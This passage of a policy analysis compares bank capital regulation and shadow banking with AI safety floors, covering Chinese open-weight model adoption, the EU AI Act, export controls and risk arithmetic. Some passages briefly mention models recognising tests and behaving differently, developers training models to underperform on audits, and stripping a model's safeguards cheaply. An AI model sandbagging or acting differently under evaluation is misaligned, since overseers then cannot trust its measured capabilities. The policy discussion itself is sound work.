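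Some large American companies were already using Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, after a seven-month investigation. It concentrates on the home rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of what the companies told the committees:

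- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which is built into a larger system, could take six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
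- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the model underneath.

These examples show that some American companies use Chinese models for real work, but not how common this is. The committees chose the three companies, and the chairmen concede that much of the use is hard to track. Sales figures don't help much because anyone can download the weights, and Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A regulator who measured a leak into open-weight models by developers' revenue could therefore miss most of it.

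### Why companies chose Chinese models

The chairmen treat this adoption as a security risk. They compare it to the spread of the Chinese company Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5bn programme to remove. They also worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Their 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

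The report attributes American companies' shift to Chinese models to price, ease of customisation and performance close to the frontier, and does not show that safety rules caused it. The chairmen had already listed similar reasons for the shift in July, in the letter to DoorDash that accompanied the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). That month, ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) linked the models' growing popularity in the United States to low cost and efficiency.

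American safety rules were also too light to explain much of the price difference. In the earlier example, safety duties cost a company $10m a year, or 0.1% of its $10bn revenue. Removing that cost would still leave a proprietary model far more expensive than a free download. Ease of customisation has even less to do with safety law. Airbnb can adapt Qwen and run it on servers of its choice because Alibaba published the weights. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private mostly for commercial reasons.

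State support may account for some of the low prices. The chairmen say leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If so, a common safety floor would leave that advantage in place, just as the 1988 Accord left Japanese banks with their government guarantee.

American use of Chinese models therefore looks like ordinary competition so far, not leakage, but it could show where a leak would go. If a future law delayed American models or made them much more expensive, companies already running Chinese models could quickly expand their use. Switching models can also be faster than switching banks, because a borrower has to persuade a new lender to trust it, while DoorDash's engineers can download a model and test it the same day.

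### A dangerous ability arrives five months later

The report's most useful evidence for a safety floor is about the capabilities of foreign models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen add that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

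No law had kept Mythos Preview off the general market, but the case suggests roughly how long a strict national rule might delay an ability that foreign developers are also close to. Five months is enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but not to make the ability permanently safe. This is one comparison in one field, and the delay could be longer for abilities that need secret data or laboratory work.

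Attackers also choose their models regardless of which country's rules apply. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point in July when he argued against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios reports that he thought a ban would do little about the real threat, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

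A foreign bank's London branch at least had to meet its home country's 8% minimum, the same kind of rule as Britain's. Chinese AI developers also have rules to follow, but different ones. Abiri describes China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require companies to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The measures apply to services for the public in China and do not set safety conditions for a copy of Qwen on an American server.

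### Withholding products from strict markets

Developers have kept several AI products out of Europe, at least for a time. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Irish privacy regulators raised questions. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and released them there the following spring. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

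These cases all predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they are evidence about European regulation in general rather than about safety rules. A company may also blame the regulator for a delay when its product isn't ready in enough languages, or in the hope that disappointed customers will pressure legislators.

Withholding a product is an unusual kind of leakage because it complies with the strict country's rule. A model that does not meet European requirements is not sold in Europe. But some harms cross borders more easily than products do. A model that can help someone design a pathogen puts Europeans at risk even if its developer sells it only in America. Europeans may also still use the withheld product indirectly. Meta's licence let people in the EU use services that other companies had built with the withheld Llama models.

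### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act avoids the gap that let foreign branches escape British capital requirements. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet and offering the model as a download both count. OpenAI and Moonshot AI therefore have the same duties as a French developer if they offer similar models there.

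A foreign developer must also appoint a representative inside the EU before offering its model there, which gives the European AI Office a contact. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this requirement and from some documentation duties, unless the model was trained with 10^25 operations or more. Such a model falls in the Act's upper tier, where the full safety duties apply.

The Act can also apply to a model whose licence excludes Europe. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. This closes a loophole but burdens the second company, which may know little about how the developer trained the model.

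Enforcing a rule on foreign developers is harder than extending it to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that earns billions in Europe will take those powers seriously, but one with no European office, staff or paying customers may not. Withdrawing an open-weight model also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

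The Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply only to models offered in the EU, whereas Britain's capital requirement depended on the lender's legal form. The duties don't cover a model that a developer offers only outside the EU, or an American company's research with an unreleased model in California. The Act can therefore protect European customers from an untested foreign model, but it can't make the developer test the model for people elsewhere.

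### China's draft export controls

China may itself limit how freely its technology spreads. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes what the draft would and would not cover:

| How a foreign customer gets the technology | Treatment under the draft |
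|---|---|
| Uses a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Downloads technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Has a restricted model deployed on servers abroad | Covered |
| Receives listed technology through a new open-source export | Covered, with simplified licensing |

Companies that have downloaded Kimi K3 or Qwen could therefore keep using them, but they might not be able to download future models. If Beijing refused a licence for one, foreign companies could still use it through a programming interface, but they could not adapt it freely or keep their data on their own servers. That would remove two of the main attractions for American companies and make Airbnb's arrangement impossible.

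The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls could reduce a leak out of America or Europe, but they would not be a safety floor, because they set no standard that a model has to meet before people in China can use it. If a strict American rule pushed customers towards Chinese open-weight models, the size of the leak would depend partly on which models Beijing allowed developers to release. The House chairmen see signs that supply is already tightening. Under some new licences, big commercial users have to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the best Chinese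 models.

### Whether strict rules help foreign competitors

Many American politicians and companies believe that strict rules at home would hand the market to China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. OpenAI told the US government that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead. According to Abiri, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. In 2023, for example, China dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before release.

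There is a reasonable economic argument behind this. If American developers must spend eight weeks on testing and Chinese developers need not, the Chinese developers can release sooner and spend the money they save on something else. The British study shows that customers respond to such a difference. Foreign branches had a capital advantage of only a few percentage points, yet they replaced a third of the lending that regulated banks cut.

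Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails to achieve its own aims. A technological lead does not last long enough to be worth the sacrifice, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Well-designed rules also don't have to slow companies much, because clear duties reduce uncertainty for developers and investors. And if every country drops its safeguards to keep up, all of them become less secure. Abiri draws partly on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness.

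Abiri's point about shrinking leads is a good reply to the hope that a few years of deregulation will bring lasting dominance, but it is less reassuring about market share. Suppose American models lead by six months and a rule delays each release by eight weeks. Customers who want the best model will still buy American, because a lead of about four months remains. If the lead is only four weeks, the same rule puts the foreign model ahead for a month in every cycle. When rivals catch up faster, a country gains less from giving up its safety rules but may lose more customers by keeping them.

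The comparison with environmental rules is also imperfect. A steelworks is expensive to move, so its owner puts up with a fairly costly rule. But a company can sometimes replace an AI model by changing a few lines of code, although DoorDash's six-month estimate shows that it can take much longer.

Much depends on whether the rule covers foreign models too. Amodei wants compulsory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, foreign or domestic, open-weight or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Under such a rule, Moonshot AI would have to test a new model before offering it in the United States, just as Anthropic would. Quartz reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its closed models from open competitors. Amodei denied this but acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American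 companies from competition. A testing rule could also shield them if regulators made the tests needlessly expensive or applied them more strictly to foreign companies.

A rule that bound every model sold in the United States would not equalize competition in other countries. A customer in Brazil could choose between an American model that had spent eight weeks in testing and a Chinese model that had not, and neither American nor European law would require the Chinese developer to do more testing. American developers already earn much of their revenue abroad, so they would still have a reason to oppose a strict national rule. American banks raised the same objection to capital requirements in 1983.

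## When a floor that leaks is still worth having

When regulated banks in Britain cut their lending, foreign branches replaced about a third of what was cut, so the leak weakened the rule but didn't cancel it. But if work becomes much more dangerous once it moves outside a rule, total risk may end up higher than it was with no rule.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that an activity carries 10 units of risk when there is no rule, and that a floor cuts this to 4 for everyone it covers. A share s of the activity then moves outside the perimeter, where the risk is r:

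total risk = 4(1 − s) + rs

The floor helps as long as the total stays below 10, which means that s must be less than 6 ÷ (r − 4).

| Risk outside (r) | Share that can leave before the floor does harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 34 | 20% |
| 64 | 10% |

If the firms that leave stay as risky as they were before the rule, the floor helps unless everyone leaves. If leaving makes them 60% riskier, the floor stops helping once half the activity has left.

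This formula uses the share of all activity that leaks, which is much smaller than the British figure of a third because that was a share of the lending that banks cut. For each one-point rise in capital requirements, only 2% or 3% of regulated banks' lending leaked. A one-point rise also reduces risk by less than a cut from 10 to 4. Suppose it cuts risk from 10 to 9.5 and 2.5% of the banks' lending moves outside them. The risk there would have to reach about 30, three times the original level, before the rule did harm.

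It is easy to overestimate r, because the riskiest firms may be the most eager to leave. Suppose half the activity has a risk of 5 and the other half 15. A floor that cuts risk by 60% drives out the riskier half, whose risk stays at 15, and lowers the rest to 2. The firms outside now look three times as risky as the covered firms were before the rule, but total risk has fallen from 10 to 8.5. A floor raises total risk only if it makes some firms riskier than they would have been without it.

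Dávila and Walther (2024) generalize this calculation in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments* and apply it to shadow banks. To decide whether to tighten a rule that some activity escapes, a regulator needs to know how strongly that activity responds to the rule and how much harm it causes that those responsible don't bear. Three other models explain why activity outside a rule might become riskier, with different implications for what the regulator should do.

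### How a tighter rule can backfire

*Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015) models an economy in which households pay for goods with claims on a bank, much as people pay from a bank account. When those claims turn out to be worth less than expected, the businesses that had planned to sell to the households lose money too. The bank ignores these losses and borrows too much, so a regulator limits how much it can borrow against its risky loans.

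The bank can get round the limit by secretly selling a further claim on its loans to a money market fund, which gets the cash from the same households. The fund can't tell good loans from bad ones and knows that a bank with bad loans is eager to sell, so it pays less than a good loan is worth, say 80 cents on the dollar. If the regulator lowers the borrowing limit by $10m and the bank still wants the cash, the bank must sell $12.5m of claims to raise it. The households then bear $2.5m more risk than under the looser limit.

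Tightening the rule over this range only does harm, since the bank raises the same cash and everyone else bears more risk. Plantin finds two ways to avoid this. The regulator can relax the limit until secret sales are no longer worth the discount, which brings the borrowing back where the regulator can see it. Or it can tighten the limit far beyond the point at which the bank has sold everything it can. The second option does better if the bank will seldom want to use the shadow market, because the strict limit then makes the bank very safe most of the time. It is also possible that the best limit is loose enough that the bank never uses the fund, in which case shadow banking makes no difference.

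The model shows that a tighter rule can do harm, but it doesn't estimate how often one would. When Plantin replaces the fund's suspicion with other costs of secret trading, the result holds only if those costs rise slowly relative to how fast the bank runs out of profitable uses for the cash. The regulator in the model also has no power over the secret sales. This fairly describes the conduits before 2007, which the banks themselves used to get round the rule. It fits today's private credit funds less well, because they are separate lenders and many have far more capital than a bank.

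### When caution inside encourages risk outside

Firms that were never covered can also react to a rule. Bengui and Bianchi (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages*, use numbers from Argentina to model a small economy whose people borrow from abroad. In a bad year prices fall, and lenders respond by lowering everyone's borrowing limit, so each person's debt makes a crisis worse for the others. The government taxes borrowing to discourage it, but can tax only some borrowers. The rest borrow more, because the taxed borrowers' caution has made a crisis less likely.

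Even so, the tax prevents most financial crises. They occur in about 5.5% of years without the tax and in about 0.5% if everyone pays it. When half the population escapes it, crises are only slightly more common than when everyone pays, because the government compensates by setting a higher tax for the other half.

In principle, a leak could justify either a lower tax or a higher one. The tax achieves less when other people's borrowing offsets part of its effect, which is a reason to lower it. But the extra borrowing also makes a crisis more damaging, so preventing one becomes more valuable. In the simulations, the second effect is stronger, and the leak justifies a higher tax.

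Plantin often recommends the opposite, a looser rule. The recommendations differ largely because Plantin's bank can move its own borrowing into shadow banking whenever the rule becomes too tight, while Bengui and Bianchi mostly hold the uncovered group at a fixed size. That assumption is generous, because others would like to join the group. When it is small, its members gain about twice as much from the policy as the people who pay for it, since they enjoy the same stability without the tax. Bengui and Bianchi sketch a version in which people can pay to escape, but they don't estimate how many would.

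### A model that recommends doubling down

Begenau and Landvoigt (2021), in *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, fitted a model of commercial and shadow banks to American data from 1999 to 2019. Starting from a capital requirement of 10%, they raised it step by step and let both kinds of bank adjust:

| Capital requirement | Commercial banks' default rate | Shadow banks' default rate | Shadow banks' share of bank debt | Gain in welfare |
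|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.30% | 32.0% | |
| 13% | 0.08% | 0.31% | 32.8% | 0.046% |
| 16% | 0.02% | 0.32% | 33.4% | 0.054% |
| 20% | Below 0.01% | 0.34% | 34.2% | 0.044% |
| 30% | About 0% | 0.40% | 36.4% | 0.005% |

In the model, the best capital requirement is 16%. At that level commercial banks default 89% less often and shadow banks 7% more often. Some business moves to shadow banks, but that shift and their added risk are small next to the improvement at commercial banks. Above 16%, welfare falls mainly because banks issue fewer of the deposits people find useful, not because shadow banks fail more. The welfare gains are tiny throughout and almost the same at 13% as at 20%, so the model is better evidence that leakage doesn't defeat the rule than that 16% is the right number.

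A higher capital requirement has two opposing effects on how much shadow banks borrow. Deposit insurance lets commercial banks borrow cheaply and offer their shareholders good returns, so shadow banks have to borrow heavily to compete. A higher requirement shrinks the commercial banks' advantage and eases this pressure. But it also makes deposits scarcer, so savers accept lower interest on shadow banks' debt, which encourages shadow banks to borrow more. The second effect is slightly stronger, so on balance shadow banks borrow slightly more.

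The model assumes that both kinds of bank own the same assets and that shadow banks are initially only slightly more likely to default than commercial banks. In the break-even formula, this means r is close to 10, and at that value the leak can hardly cancel the floor's benefit. A model in which shadow banks were much more fragile could give a different answer.

### When one failure is enough

The break-even formula adds up risk in proportion to activity, which suits bank losses. It doesn't suit a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, which even a small developer's model could cause. For harms like these, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe. If each developer's risk is independent of the others', that is:

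chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

where each p is one developer's chance. Here are some results for ten developers, with made-up numbers:

| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ten at 1% (no floor) | 9.6% |
| Nine covered at 0.1%, one outside at 1% | 1.9% |
| Nine covered at 0.1%, one outside at 5% | 5.9% |
| Nine covered at 0.1%, one outside at 8.7% | 9.6% |
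| Ten covered at 0.1% | 1.0% |

A floor that misses one developer still removes four fifths of the risk. That outsider would have to become almost nine times as dangerous as before to cancel the benefit. A safety floor can therefore be useful without covering every developer in the world.

The hole does change what the regulator should do next. In the second row, the one outsider accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. Making the nine covered developers ten times safer again would only lower the total from 1.9% to 1.1%, while bringing the outsider under the existing floor would lower it to 1.0%. If the floor encouraged new developers to start outside it, each with a 1% risk, the tenth outsider would cancel the gain.

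If these are yearly chances, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 63% without the floor and 17% with one developer outside it. The leaky floor is far better than no floor, but few people would consider a 17% chance of catastrophe safe.

Assuming that developers' risks are independent overstates the floor's benefit. Developers use similar methods, and one hidden flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, anything that would cause a catastrophe at a careful developer would also cause one at a careless developer, so the chance of at least one catastrophe equals the riskiest developer's chance. That is 1% before the floor and still 1% after it, as long as one developer stays outside. The actual benefit is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows where.

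### What the floor requires

A floor can also do too little even without a leak. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI developers racing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. Requiring all three to use 25% would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%, while requiring them to move at the slower pace that is best for them as a group would reduce it to 4.1%.

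The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a forecast. The large gap between the two rules comes from the model's assumption that knowledge from safety research builds up over time, so a slower pace gives developers much more of it before they reach the most dangerous stage. If that assumption is roughly right, a leaky rule on speed could do more good than a watertight rule on safety spending.

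The floor would have to bind most developers, though. When only one developer in Gan's model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down a little, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

### Outsiders who are behind

The table for ten developers assumes the outsider is as capable as the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make nearly the opposite assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model of two competing firms, the danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of current safety knowledge, so a firm that is behind adds no risk until it takes the lead.

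On that assumption, a floor that stops the leader can gain time even if it doesn't bind the outsider. Suppose the leader's capability is 100, safety knowledge is at 90 and an outsider is at 70. Safety knowledge gains 5 points a year and the outsider gains 10. If a rule holds the leader at 100, safety knowledge catches up after two years, and the outsider doesn't overtake it until the end of the fourth. The danger therefore shrinks for two years and is absent for the next two. But if the outsider starts at 95, it passes the leader within six months, and danger then grows about as fast as it would have with no rule. The Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview's cyberattack skills after five months is closer to the second case, at least in that field.

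The assumption is too strong for abilities that stay dangerous after a better model comes out, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less able to sustain mutual restraint when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. An outsider that doesn't have to report what its internal models can do is well placed to try this.

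Being behind may also make a developer more reckless. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which offered a way to catch up. If real developers behave the same way, an outsider's risk could be closer to 5% than to 1%. The result doesn't clearly count against a floor, though, because a rule that slows the leaders leaves the outsider less far behind. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done, so careful leaders might make followers more careful. But the covered developers might be the ones to lose ground under a floor, and they could then be tempted to cut corners in ways the regulator doesn't notice. This evidence comes from people playing a simplified game, without a company's lawyers, investors or reputation.

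### Other differences between banks and AI developers

A supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement from 8% to 9% and see from its accounts whether it has complied. Banks gamed this requirement with conduits and internal models, but supervisors at least had a figure to check. Safety work has no such figure, and an AI developer can run every test on a list and learn little from them. This weakens the case for an AI floor, because risk inside the perimeter may fall less than the regulator believes. If it falls from 10 to 7 instead of 4, and the risk outside is 16, the floor starts to do harm when a third of the activity leaves rather than half.

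Banks also have strong reasons to stay regulated. Farhi and Tirole (2018), in *Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation*, describe regulation as part of a bargain in which a bank accepts supervision and in return gets deposit insurance and access to emergency central bank loans. Supervision limits the risks banks take, which makes this support cheaper for the state to provide. A bank can threaten to leave the regulated sector, so the state has to make the bargain attractive enough to keep it, for example by undercharging for the insurance.

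AI developers get no such package for complying with a safety law, so a strict law would give them more reason to leave than a bank has. Begenau and Landvoigt's reassuring result also applies less well to AI for this reason. The shadow banks in their model stay fairly safe partly because the higher requirement takes away an advantage that insured banks had over them. An AI safety floor would add to covered developers' costs without taking away any such advantage.

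AI models are easy to copy, so leaks are faster and harder to reverse than in banking. When a regulator relaxes a capital rule or extends it to nonbanks, lending can move back to banks as old loans fall due. A regulator cannot recall downloaded weights, so a floor for AI has to work before a dangerous model spreads.

But safety methods can be copied as well. A bank's capital protects only its own creditors, whereas a developer that finds a better way to detect deception in its models can publish it, and outsiders can use it with little effort. If a floor leads covered developers to produce and share more of this work, it could lower the risk outside the floor to below 10. The floor would then reduce total risk even if much of the activity moved outside it. The benefit depends on outsiders wanting to use the methods and on covered developers not keeping them secret for commercial reasons.

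The supply of chips is the difference from banking that most favours an AI floor. A new lender needs only money, which it can raise almost anywhere, but a developer training a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. This limits the number of developers outside the rules, which matters a great deal when any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The protection weakens as training gets cheaper, and it does little against people who download a finished model.

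## What regulators did to stop the leaks, and which remedies suit AI

After the run of 2007, regulators turned first to the conduits, where banks had kept most of the risk. They later made the capital ratio harder to game, tried to supervise important nonbanks and stopped foreign branches from escaping some local rules. The newest American remedy instead lowers banks' requirements, partly to win lending back from nonbanks.

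### Counting the vehicle as part of the bank

In 2009 the board that sets American accounting standards changed its test for off-balance-sheet vehicles. Since 2010 a bank that directs a vehicle's main activities, and could bear significant losses or gains from it, has had to include the vehicle in its own accounts. A bank can no longer avoid this by selling an outsider a small note that absorbs the expected loss, as Citibank had done. In January 2010 US bank regulators also scrapped their 2004 exemption for conduit assets. A bank that consolidates a conduit holding $100m of company loans now needs about $8m of capital, the same as if it had made the loans itself.

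The Basel Committee raised the capital charge for off-balance-sheet vehicles. For banks using the standard weights, it set the conversion factor on a promise of cash to such a vehicle at 50%, whatever the promise's length, so these banks no longer gained by promising for 364 days at a time. In March 2026, US regulators proposed a similar rule for lending commitments in general. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a single factor of 40% would apply to every commitment that a bank can't cancel at will, which may make some promises to commercial paper programmes more expensive. A $100m promise with a 100% risk weight would need $3.2m of capital, four times as much as a short-term promise of the same size needed under the 2004 rule.

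Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduit assets before the crisis, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This is the best evidence for the remedy, but it comes from only two countries. The later decline of the American conduit market proves little, because investors had also stopped trusting it.

A bank may also rescue a vehicle it never promised to support. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49bn of assets from its structured investment vehicles onto its balance sheet, though it had no legal duty to. In its 2017 guidelines on this "step-in risk", the Basel Committee asks banks to identify vehicles they might feel forced to rescue, but imposes no automatic capital charge.

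The equivalent rule for AI would treat a partner's or spin-off's model as the large developer's own if the large developer directs the training or has the main right to use the model. In the earlier example, where a small partner finishes a large company's model, the large company would have California's full duties for the finished model, even though it never crossed the 10^26-operation threshold itself. Legislators would need to add up affiliates' compute as well as their revenue, and widen the definition of an affiliate.

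An informal understanding might not show up in a contract as an exclusive licence would. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would therefore let officials designate companies case by case if they were "plainly structured to evade the rules". This remedy puts little burden on honest developers, but it does nothing about a developer that is truly independent.

### Adding a cruder measure as a backstop

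Risk weights are precise but easy to game, so Basel III added two simpler limits. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, including off-balance-sheet ones. A bank with $100bn of government bonds weighted at 0% needs no capital for them under the risk-weighted rule but $3bn under the leverage ratio. The output floor prevents a bank that uses its own models from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure calculated with the standard weights. If the standard figure is $100bn and the bank's models produce $50bn, the bank must use $72.5bn.

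Because the leverage ratio treats every asset alike, a bank constrained by it can swap safe assets for risky ones without needing more capital. The economists Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found that European banks constrained by the ratio took slightly more risk, but that their extra capital more than offset it. The ratio therefore works best alongside risk weights.

The United States has recently weakened this backstop. *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026) reports that the eight largest American banks had to meet a leverage ratio of 5% until April 2026, when a new rule cut it to about 3.9% on average. Regulators justified the cut by saying that risk-weighted requirements would still constrain the banks, then proposed to lower those requirements too. According to *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026), the March 2026 proposals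 reduce requirements for the largest deposit-taking banks by 2.3 percentage points more than they would have with the old leverage ratio in place.

The same proposals leave out the output floor for market risk. They use the standard method as a ceiling instead, so a bank whose own model gives a higher risk figure may use the lower standard one. The omission matters less for ordinary loans, because the proposals would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk.

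A bank must meet both the risk-weighted ratio and the leverage ratio, so the stricter one binds. The American AI laws combine their tests in the opposite way. California's full duties apply only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one.

A second test would work as a backstop only if the law covered any developer that met at least one of the tests. The tests could be, for example, training a model with more than 10^26 operations, spending $1bn a year on AI research, or having a model that shows a dangerous ability when evaluated. The law would then cover a rich company with an efficient model and a small company with a dangerous one. It would also cover some harmless developers, so the first duty could be to evaluate the model, with the expensive duties depending on the result.

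The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* combines measures in this way, although its aim is to slow AI development. Developers would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A developer could cheat by having a "customer" generate training data and send it back, so the rule would also ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data.

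Auditors would separately measure how capable the developer's models had become, including internal ones, and the government would tighten the shares if progress was too fast. A developer might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks. A developer could manipulate either measure, but it would have to manipulate both at once to evade the limits.

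### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta takes the Basel comparison furthest, with three scores that together decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. The first is the measure of how far a failure could spread, which multiplies compute by autonomy and reach. The second measures how thoroughly people have tried to break the model:

testing score = hours × independence × access, added up over all testers

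Independence runs from just above 0 to 1. For access, Mehta suggests these provisional weights:

| What the tester can use | Access weight |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and internal workings | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.7 |
| A programming interface with raised usage limits | 0.4 |
| An ordinary programming interface | 0.2 |

An hour of testing with full access counts as much as five hours through the ordinary interface, which gives developers a reason to open their models to outsiders. Padding could also raise the score, since a thousand hours of the same attack would count for more than a hundred hours of inventive attacks, so Mehta would discount repeated work.

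The third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long tasks. Its weakness is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

A model with a high first score, a low third score or too little testing would need stronger safeguards, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. The most important developers would also face stricter company-wide requirements, much as the largest banks face a capital surcharge.

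Mehta regards gaming as the most serious structural weakness and borrows the idea of the output floor to limit it. Officials would publish standard tables for autonomy and reach, and developers would disclose their own score beside the standard one. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train and the tables give it 0.6 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. Multiplying the three gives a standard score of 3 × 10^25. If the developer claims 0.3 and 0.25 instead, its own score is 7.5 × 10^24, and anyone can see that it puts the risk at a quarter of the standard figure.

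Requirements would also tighten when the industry's capabilities were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules which sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government, and that developers find a moving threshold harder to game. The risk from a lending boom shrinks as borrowers repay, but an AI model keeps its abilities when progress slows, so it is hard to see why its safeguards should relax.

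The larger problem is that nobody has shown that these scores predict harm. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's estimated default rates with actual defaults. Mehta accepts that critics may see "estimates layered on estimates" that give false assurance. Until a pilot tests the scores, they seem better suited to choosing which models need a closer look than to setting exact safeguards.

### Supervising important outsiders

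The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators that can put a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's failure could threaten the financial system. The council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, along with GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. GE Capital then cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term funding, and the council released it in 2016. A court overturned MetLife's designation that year, and the council had released AIG and Prudential by the end of 2018.

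GE Capital's retreat suggests that designation can make a firm safer, though General Electric's investors also wanted it to leave finance. Still, the power to designate firms has proved fragile. MetLife spent more than a year in litigation, and the council's policy has changed with the government. Mehta notes that the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

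In 2013 the FSB recommended a broader approach, in which national authorities judge a nonbank by what it does rather than by its legal form. They would examine a fund or a finance company if it used money that investors could withdraw quickly to make long loans. They could then choose a remedy, such as limits on withdrawals or borrowing. Firms would find it harder to escape oversight by changing their legal form, but the FSB cannot bind its members, so the result depends on what each country does.

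Designation suits AI because a small developer can suddenly become important. The European AI Office already has the power to move a model into the upper tier. It would have to act much faster than the American council did, since most models would no longer be at the frontier after a year-long court case. A law could set the criteria in advance and keep basic safeguards in force during an appeal. Officials would also need the right to test a model before deciding, or they would have little basis for singling out its developer.

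### An industry-run regulator

Someone has to keep updating what the rules cover, and several prominent people want the industry to do much of that work. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the supporters. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

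FINRA's main attraction is that a broker can't leave for a laxer regulator. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that every brokerage must join, and more than 3,000 have. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI version would let rival developers agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

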